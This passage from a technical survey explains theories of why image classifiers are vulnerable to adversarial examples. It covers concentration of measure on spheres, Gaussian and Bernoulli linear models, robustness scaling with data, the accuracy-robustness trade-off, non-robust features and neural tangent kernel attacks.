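Gilmer and colleagues also started from a perfect network, with all the coefficients set correctly, and continued training it. After 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Training lowered the average loss by making the network more confident about typical points, while the worst-case loss rose.

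### Why rare errors are close to most points

The central result is a theorem that applies to any classifier, whatever its architecture. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The errors might be scattered or gathered in one place.
2. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest from the other points, on average, is a *cap*, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest surroundings.
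3. Place the cap around the north pole, so that it contains every point above some height. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. With 500 dimensions, heights approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.045.
4. A cap with 1% of the area therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of only 0.104.
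5. Most of the sphere's area is also near the equator. A typical point is about 0.104 from the cap, and 99% of points are within 0.21 of it.

In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of a unit sphere's surface starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. High-dimensional spaces, by contrast, tend to have nearly all their volume close to any set of moderate size, which is called *concentration of measure*.

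In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For a fixed error rate μ, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The table gives the bound for a sphere of radius 1. Its last two columns set d to the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image and in a typical ImageNet input.

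| Share of points misclassified | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.315 | 0.127 | 0.018 |

Tripling the distance requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a trillion.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks, from the quadratic network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. At error rates high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit for every network. For the first network, an error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow an average distance of up to 0.23, and the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

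"Adversarial Spheres" concludes that, on this dataset, a model can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. A nonzero test error is enough to make it vulnerable, even without another flaw such as excessive linearity.

The theorem does not imply that errors are unavoidable, and the quadratic network made none when trained on enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. If we link every pair of points separated by less than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one dense group and the outer points remain isolated. A small perturbation does not change this pattern.

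### Testing the argument on images

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to test whether the argument still applies to them. They searched for a set of images that makes up a given share of the data and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. If such a set has few neighbours, a classifier could in principle misclassify that share of images and still be robust. For ℓ∞ attacks, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as misclassified.

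On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a set containing 14.2% of the images grew to 29.2% when expanded to include every image within that distance. An adversarially trained network with a similar ordinary error rate, 12.7%, had an error rate of 53.0% under attack, so concentration of measure could explain at most part of its vulnerability. On handwritten digits, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the expanded set's size (8.3%) was much closer to the trained network's error rate under attack (10.7%), which suggested that the network was already near the limit set by concentration.

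Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) overturned the result for digits with a better search. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, they looked for error sets on one side of a flat cut. They first tested this on artificial data from a normal distribution, where the smallest possible expanded set contains 84.13% of the data. Their search found one containing 84.18%, while a search using boxes gave no useful answer.

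For digits, Prescott and colleagues found an error set that grew from about 1.3% to only 1.8%. For CIFAR-10, they found one that grew from 5.2% to 6.3%, whereas the best box-based set of similar size grew to 18.1%. They conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of vulnerability on these datasets.

No one knows how to train a classifier with these error sets. The searches use only the images and ignore their labels, so they can place the errors anywhere. Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that this can be unrealistic. If the data form two round clusters, one for each class, the best place for the errors is on the far side of a cluster, where the points are easiest for a real classifier to label correctly.

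Zhang and Evans therefore required the errors to fall on more ambiguous images, using a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. For a classifier with 8% ordinary error and a budget of 8/255, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best trained network at the time reached 66%. Zhang and Evans set the required level of ambiguity based on the errors of existing networks, so the 82% depends partly on how those networks fail as well as on the images.

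### Data that allow robust classifiers

The same geometry can be used in the other direction, to work out what data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that if a classifier's error under ℓ2 attacks of size ε is at most δ, at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its data in a region of volume no more than

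C · e^(−dε)

Here C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. A point is safe only if every point within ε of it gets the same label. The safe points are therefore those left after we shrink the class's region by ε on every side, and in high dimensions they fill very little volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.99 leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

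Pal and colleagues call data packed into a small volume "concentrated". *Localised* is a clearer term, because "concentrated" is easily confused with concentration of measure, which helps the attacker, whereas this property can help the defender.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the data are localised and the regions for different classes are far enough apart. The separation is needed because two classes could occupy the same small region. If each region contains a share 1 − δ of its class, and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of another class's region, then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under attack. Roughly, this classifier assigns each class its own region and all points within ε of it.

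In one example, both classes lie on a sphere, with the first packed around the north pole and the second spread evenly over the rest. A hyperplane separates them robustly, because in high dimensions nearly all of the second class is near the equator. An earlier impossibility theorem for spheres does not rule this out, because its guarantee weakens as the maximum density of a class rises, and the first class's density has no maximum.

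Real images seem to be localised too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of smaller sizes and found that the classes became more localised as resolution rose. This weakens the usual impossibility theorems. One of them, for pixels between 0 and 1, states that a classifier gets a point wrong or can be fooled within an ℓ2 distance of ε with probability at least

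1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the maximum density of the class, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the space. If a class fills the whole space evenly, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough at least 99.3% of the time. But if each of 3,072 pixels keeps to half its range, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than about 26. The longest possible perturbation is only about 55.

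Even so, the networks became easier to attack as image resolution increased. Unlike Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, these larger images contained new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to the data and geometry or to the networks' design.

Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, offer an explanation similar to boundary tilting. If images vary in only a few of the available dimensions, training barely constrains a network's behaviour in the others, so a small step away from the data can change the label. They argue that good performance and vulnerability therefore go together.

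That conclusion is too strong, because Pal and colleagues show that localised data can allow robust classifiers. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti illustrate their argument with logistic regression, assuming that the weights the data do not determine end up random. But gradient descent changes the weights only in directions in which the data lie. Weights that start at zero in the other directions stay at zero, and an attacker gains nothing by changing an input in those directions. Localised data therefore allow fragile classifiers, but whether training produces one depends partly on the starting weights and regularisation.

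### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the network rather than the data. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many dimensions that every image, including those of dogs and aeroplanes, is close to the "cat" set. They call the mismatch with human perception *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

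To sample the set, they start with random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping when it passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal axes:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally along three axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is 3. The second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous.

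For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a single class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the ratio was over 135,000, and it was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

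Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random starting points were farther from those sets. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. For one of them, with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked recognisably like horses, dogs and deer, while samples from the less robust networks looked like noise.

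A toy calculation supports the link between dimension and distance. If the set is an ellipsoid with k dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point is about

(D − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each missing dimension adds one sixth. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

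If a network's confidence varies continuously, however, the set of images above 90% confidence has the full 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. The participation ratio therefore measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on how the researchers collected them.

All the samples started as noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the figures for the two standard networks. The simplest explanation is that these networks are so easy to fool that the samples barely moved from where they started. If so, a high measured dimension is partly a result of vulnerability and is not independent evidence of what causes vulnerability.

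The recognisable animals suggest that robust networks differ in more than the distance the samples travel. But the comparison of 18 networks shows only a correlation, and nobody had trained any of them specifically to lower the dimension. A direct test would train a network to lower the dimension, without adversarial training, and measure whether robustness improved. The spheres also show that a very small set of errors can lie close to most points. The first network's errors were too rare to find in 20 million samples, but the nearest error was only 0.18 from a typical point.

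### What carries over from the spheres

The proof that adversarial examples exist for the two spheres relies on evenly spread data, and the searches on real images suggest that the same mechanism is not why image classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers whether the sphere bound explains practical adversarial examples and answers "likely not by itself".

The theorem limits the distance to the nearest error but not its direction. If the errors formed a single cap, moving in the same direction would lead to an error from nearly every point, much like a universal perturbation. The quadratic network instead has a separate weakness along each axis with a wrong coefficient. Gilmer and colleagues did not test either pattern on images.

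The error rate accurately predicts how far away the errors are on the spheres, but not on handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues found a set containing 1% of the digits that was an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, yet its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the data would allow errors about five times as far away, so something other than geometry must bring them closer.

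The proposed remedy also fails on digits. An adversarially trained network had a test error of 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, but its nearest errors were about 5.0 away. That distance may be an overestimate, but robustness still seems to have improved greatly without any reduction in test error. This could not have happened on the spheres, because the trained networks were already close to the limit for their error rates.

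## Linear models on data with a known distribution

Other researchers used artificial data like that in the two-sphere experiments, but chose distributions simple enough for a linear classifier, so that they could calculate the best classifier, the number of examples needed to find it and the damage an attacker can do. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy, however many training examples there are.

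### Two Gaussian classes

In Schmidt and colleagues' main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a fixed vector of d numbers, unknown to the learner, with Euclidean length √d. The noise in each feature is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At that level, a single feature is almost useless for telling the classes apart.

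Together, the features are very useful. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner with one labelled example can use w = yx as the weights. A new point from the positive class then has an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The average is almost four standard deviations above zero, so this classifier labels about 99.99% of new points correctly.

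The same classifier is very easy to attack. With any linear classifier, an attacker who can change each feature by ε can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁. Most of each weight here is noise from the single training example. This noise mostly cancels out on ordinary data, but an attacker can make it add up by matching its signs. Since ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, an ε of 0.5 shifts the score by more than 20,000 and fools the classifier almost every time. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, the same attack would shift the score by only 5,000 and would almost never succeed.

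Averaging yx over more examples makes the classifier more robust by reducing the noise in the weights. At ε = 0.5, the classifier withstands about 29% of attacks with four examples, half with about five, and more than 99% with ten. With a million features and the noise scaled up to match, it needs about 48 examples to withstand half. A hundred times as many features therefore requires about ten times as many examples, which matches the √d growth that Schmidt and colleagues prove.

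A cleverer learning method could not avoid this. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the learner knows only the training examples and that each entry of θ came from a standard normal distribution.
2. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some list of numbers z. As far as the learner can tell, new positive points are spread around z and new negative points are spread in the same way around −z.
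3. The attacker subtracts z from positive points and adds it to negative ones. Both classes are now centred on zero, and no classifier built from these examples can beat guessing on average.
4. The attacker may do this if no entry of z is larger than ε. With few examples the entries of z are small, around √n/σ, and the largest of d such entries is bigger by a factor of about √(log d). The attack therefore works until n reaches roughly ε²√d / log d.

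The averaging classifier needs about ε²√d examples, which is optimal up to a factor of log d. The attacker in this proof uses one perturbation for a whole class and chooses it without looking at the classifier. In this model, a shortage of data therefore leads to both universal perturbations and attacks that transfer between classifiers.

### Pixels that are black or white

Schmidt and colleagues' second model differs from their first only in the kind of data. Every feature is either +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either white or black. The two classes have opposite typical patterns, and each feature of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. This is called the Bernoulli model, after the distribution of a coin toss.

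With 10,000 pixels and τ = 0.1, each pixel matches the pattern 60% of the time, and a single example is again enough to label more than 99.9% of new images correctly. The typical score is 400, while ‖w‖₁ is 10,000, so an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 can shift the score by 1,000, which is enough to change the label. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples linear classifiers need to be robust again grows roughly as √d. Once ε exceeds 3τ, no linear classifier is robust.

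But the learner can round every pixel to +1 or −1 before computing the score. If an attacker lowers a pixel from +1 by 0.9, it is still at +0.1 and rounds back to +1. For any ε below 1, rounding removes the perturbation, and one example is enough to learn a robust classifier. The gap between ordinary and robust learning came from restricting the learner to linear classifiers.

This predicts that thresholding should make deep networks more robust on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but not on colour photographs. Both predictions held when Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed thresholding layer. On digits, the network then needed far fewer training images to become robust, and at ε = 0.1 it came close to the best robust accuracy of the time even with ordinary training. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, thresholding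 made no significant difference.

### More data for deep networks

The Gaussian model suggests that deep networks are vulnerable partly because their training sets are too small. Schmidt and colleagues found some direct signs of this. An adversarially trained network classified essentially all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

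The extra data need not have labels. In the example with 10,000 features, one labelled point produces a classifier that is right 99.99% of the time on clean data. The learner can use this classifier to label ten more points and average them, which is almost as good as having the true labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that this procedure closes the gap in the Gaussian model. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) contains a similar proof for a single labelled example.

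Carmon and colleagues then tried the procedure on networks. They took 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, labelled them with an ordinary network and added them to adversarial training. Robust accuracy reached 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the same kind of training without them. On the house-number images, using true labels for the extra images would have raised robust accuracy by at most one more percentage point.

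Researchers later generated the extra images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a very large network on 500 million samples, with about seven synthetic images for every real one. The table shows the progress on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first three scores come from the strongest of several gradient attacks, and the last two from AutoAttack.

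| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images (2017) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| The same images with an improved objective (2019) | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| With 500,000 unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| With hundreds of millions of synthetic images (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Best score on RobustBench, as listed in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

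RobustBench is the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers. The last row comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who notes that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts Bartoldson and colleagues' network first instead, but the two scores are less than two points apart.)

More data clearly helps, though better networks and training methods over the same years account for part of the improvement. Robust accuracy has risen far more slowly than in the Gaussian model, where going from four examples to ten raises it from 29% to over 99%. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the test images remain open to attack even with several thousand times as many images and much larger networks.

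Bartoldson and colleagues estimated where this would end. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is a loss that no amount of scaling removes. On the fitted curve, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

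Part of the remaining error may occur because the attack changes what the image shows. Three members of the research team reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Using GPT-4's answers as an aid, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The panel was very small, and the attack targeted the network rather than the reviewers. Still, the Gaussian model assumes that the original label remains correct after the attack, which is sometimes false for CIFAR-10 images at this attack strength.

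### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) argue in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that extra data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse on ordinary inputs. They use two Gaussian classes, the linear loss −y(w·x), and weights between −W and W. For each feature, let u be the average of y times that feature over the training set. If an attack can change each feature by up to ε, a weight w contributes −wu + ε|w| to the average loss. Training should therefore give the feature a weight of size W if |u| is greater than ε, and zero weight otherwise.

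Suppose a feature has a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 1.2. The feature is useful on clean data, but an attacker can overwhelm it. Training keeps the feature if u exceeds 1.2, which happens by chance about 42% of the time with four training examples, 16% with 100, and 2% with 400. More data therefore makes training more likely to drop the feature, which lowers performance on clean data.

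Min and colleagues identify three regimes. More data always helps against a weak attacker and eventually hurts against a strong one. Against an attacker of intermediate strength, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. This last result depends on a mistake in their formula for the trained weights, which gives a feature with |u| below ε full weight in the wrong direction, although zero weight has a lower loss under attack. With the correct weights, the loss falls steadily whenever ε is below every feature's mean, and the intermediate regime disappears from this model. More data still eventually hurts against a strong attacker, and their simulations with other losses also support this. For a support vector machine with two features, each with a mean of 1, more data increased the test loss at ε = 0.7.

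They did not test neural networks, and the evidence from networks mostly points the other way. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, the extra photographs raised accuracy both on clean images and under attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports that adversarial training on only 500 CIFAR-10 images made networks less robust to an attacker who masks small squares of the image than ordinary training did. With enough images, adversarial training made them more robust than ordinary training did.

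*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) shows mathematically that more training data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary linear models. Results for deep networks are mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on digits, but reduced it when they were plentiful. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), however, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Neither result shows that more data makes a robust network worse in absolute terms.

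### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues' model has one feature that is hard to attack and d that are easy to attack. The first feature equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier using only this average is correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one using only the strong feature.

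An attacker now shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their average moves from three standard deviations on the correct side to three on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 does not affect its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier cannot combine the two kinds of feature to get the accuracy of one and the robustness of the other. An attacked point with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary point of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary points make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of the matching attacked points right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. A classifier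 with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so the limit at 96% ordinary accuracy is 76%.

The limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution, so infinite data would not remove it. The training objective does affect the result. For a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear support vector machine with ordinary training gets over 99% accuracy on clean data and under 1% under attack. With adversarial training, it gives the weak features no weight and gets 95% on both.

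*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the model's shifted points are not proper adversarial examples by the paper's definition, because the attack changes what the data imply about the label. After the shift, a typical point has a strong feature for one class and weak features for the other. An unaltered point with those values would belong to the other class with odds of more than three million to one. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore drawing the correct inference from the distribution. The attack counts as a success only if the original label is still right. That is usually a fair assumption for photographs, because people decide the label and would not notice the change.

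### The trade-off on real images

The trade-off does appear in deep networks. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with published results for ordinary training. When the architectures matched exactly, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean images for CIFAR-10, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet, all with ℓ∞ budgets. These figures are approximate because the published results come from different training recipes. The gap has narrowed over time, but the most robust CIFAR-10 network is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the most accurate ordinary one.

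It is less clear whether the gap has to exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If two images of different classes always differ by more than 2ε in some pixel, no perturbed version of one can coincide with a perturbed version of the other, so some function labels all of them correctly under attack. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods.

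This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any realistic sample from Tsipras and colleagues' model would also be very well separated. With 10,000 weak features of variance 1, two random points typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. A classifier that memorised the sample could be perfectly robust on it, yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on new points from that distribution. Separation in a dataset rules out a conflict between accuracy and robustness only on those particular images, and the paper acknowledges that separation does not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

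Human vision is better evidence that the two goals are compatible, since people recognise most photographs with or without the perturbation. The trend with more data also suggests that some of the gap comes from a shortage of examples. But networks may get some of their accuracy from patterns that people cannot see, as one would expect from the weak features in the model.

### Training on the perturbations alone

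Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real images contain such patterns. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number (in very wide networks, one can derive such features as eigenvectors of a kernel). A feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is *non-robust* if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation within the budget. Their main experiment had four steps:

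1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Put the image in a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly every label in the new training set is wrong. With target classes chosen at random, the new network still got 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9%. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful from them.

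In a stricter version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs cats and score worse than chance. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They changed unrelated images until an adversarially trained network's representation of each one was similar to its representation of a chosen training image. This was meant to keep only the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on the new images produced a network with some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

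Gabriel Goh replied to the experiment by showing that a little information about the visible object leaks into the new labels when the targets are random. This leak accounts for only a small part of the accuracy, and it cannot explain the fixed-target version, in which the visible object points to the wrong answer. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) summarises the proposal that such "bugs" might come from limited data, overfitting or labelling errors. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples of this kind exist. Their experiment shows that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability, which is a weaker claim than the title of their paper.

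*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the features are useful outside supervised classification. It repeated the construction and trained networks on the resulting images with methods that do not use labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the non-robust images kept as little as 31% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with normal images, while those trained on the robust images kept at least 79%. Perturbations transferred well between architectures with the same kind of training, but poorly between kinds of training, even when the architecture was the same.

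These results make it harder to attribute the weakness to the data alone, as in the model with weak features, because the training method seems to determine which patterns a network picks up. They do not refute the original experiment, which concerned supervised classifiers. Li and colleagues also found that the supposedly robust images give less protection than first appeared. In one test, a network trained on them had only 12.4% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes that the weakness comes from how networks store their features.

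### The four tests

The weak-feature model predicts that attacks exist and that a perturbation carries real information about the class it imitates. The experiments with relabelled images confirmed the second prediction for supervised networks, with Nakkiran's perturbations as exceptions.

The most detailed prediction about the direction of attacks comes from another Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues solved, in which some features are noisier than others. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose two features have means of 1 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40, so an attacker should change almost only the second feature. The classifier is 98.7% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.125 from each class average. Robust training acts as if both features were noisier than they are. At one strength,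 it changes the weights to about 0.54 and 0.19, which moves the boundary to 0.98 from each class average but lowers accuracy to 85%.

The weights now point much more directly from one class average to the other. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in adversarially trained networks, whose gradients with respect to the pixels follow the visible outlines of objects much more closely than ordinary networks' gradients do. The resemblance is only qualitative, since no one has used this model to calculate the direction of an attack on a photograph.

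The predicted perturbation sizes are harder to check. In the weak-feature model, the size needed for a successful attack shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of independent features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the number of pixels is a poor substitute for d, as Tanay and Griffin showed with enlarged digits.

The two models differ most in the remedies they imply. In the Gaussian model, enough data makes even the plain averaging classifier robust, with no adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues tested this by training a network on CIFAR-10 with the 500,000 extra photographs, using only ordinary training. It reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. The weak-feature model predicts this failure, because in it ordinary training relies on the weak features however much data it has. But the weak-feature model also implies that more data should help little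 once adversarial training has discarded those features, whereas robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising as the training sets grew.

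## Kernel machines and very wide networks

Unlike the earlier proxies, a kernel machine is derived from a deep network by letting the width of each layer grow without limit. This gives a formula for the network's output after any amount of training, and the best one-step attack follows from that formula.

### From a network to a kernel

A *kernel* Θ(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. *Kernel regression* predicts the output for a new input x from its similarity to each training input:

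f(x) = c₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + cₙΘ(x, xₙ)

The coefficients c are chosen to make the predictions on the training inputs equal their labels. Let X be the list of training inputs, Y the list of labels (+1 or −1) and Θ(X, X) the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs. The solution is then

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

The sign of f(x) gives the predicted label. The formula is linear in the coefficients but usually not in x, so the decision boundary can curve.

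For a network with weights w, the *neural tangent kernel* treats two inputs as similar if the same changes to the weights raise the output for both:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

This kernel determines how training changes the network's output:

1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by −η times the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇_w f(xᵢ) over the training examples, where η is the learning rate.
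2. If the step is small, the output for any input x changes by −η times the sum of Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).
3. In an extremely wide network, Θ hardly changes during training. Each of m hidden units contributes to the output with a weight of about 1/√m, so if every unit's activity shifts by 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output shifts by 1. With 10,000 units, that is a change of only 0.01 in each.
4. If Θ is constant, the errors on the training set shrink exponentially. For a network whose output starts at zero, the prediction after training for a time t is

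f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X, X)t)) Y

As t grows, the exponential term disappears and leaves ordinary kernel regression. In the *lazy regime* of training, the weights barely move and the kernel stays fixed, whereas in the *feature-learning regime* the kernel changes as the network learns.

The formula is exact only for infinite width. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites a bound on the error at width m that shrinks roughly as m^(−1/12), so halving the bound requires a network about 4,000 times as wide. Real networks can be much closer to the formula than the bound guarantees.

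### An attack without trained weights

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use the formula to attack a network without seeing its weights. They turn f_t(x) into a probability with the logistic function σ and use the usual classification loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is (σ(f_t(x)) − ŷ)∇ₓf_t(x), where ŷ is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. The bracket is always negative for the first class and positive for the second, so the FGSM perturbation is

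δ = −yε · sign(∇ₓf_t(x))

The function f_t depends on x only through the similarities Θ(x, X). An attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and roughly how long training will last can therefore compute δ before anyone trains the network.

For a two-layer network of rectified linear units that trains only its first layer, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (½ − φ/2π) x·x′

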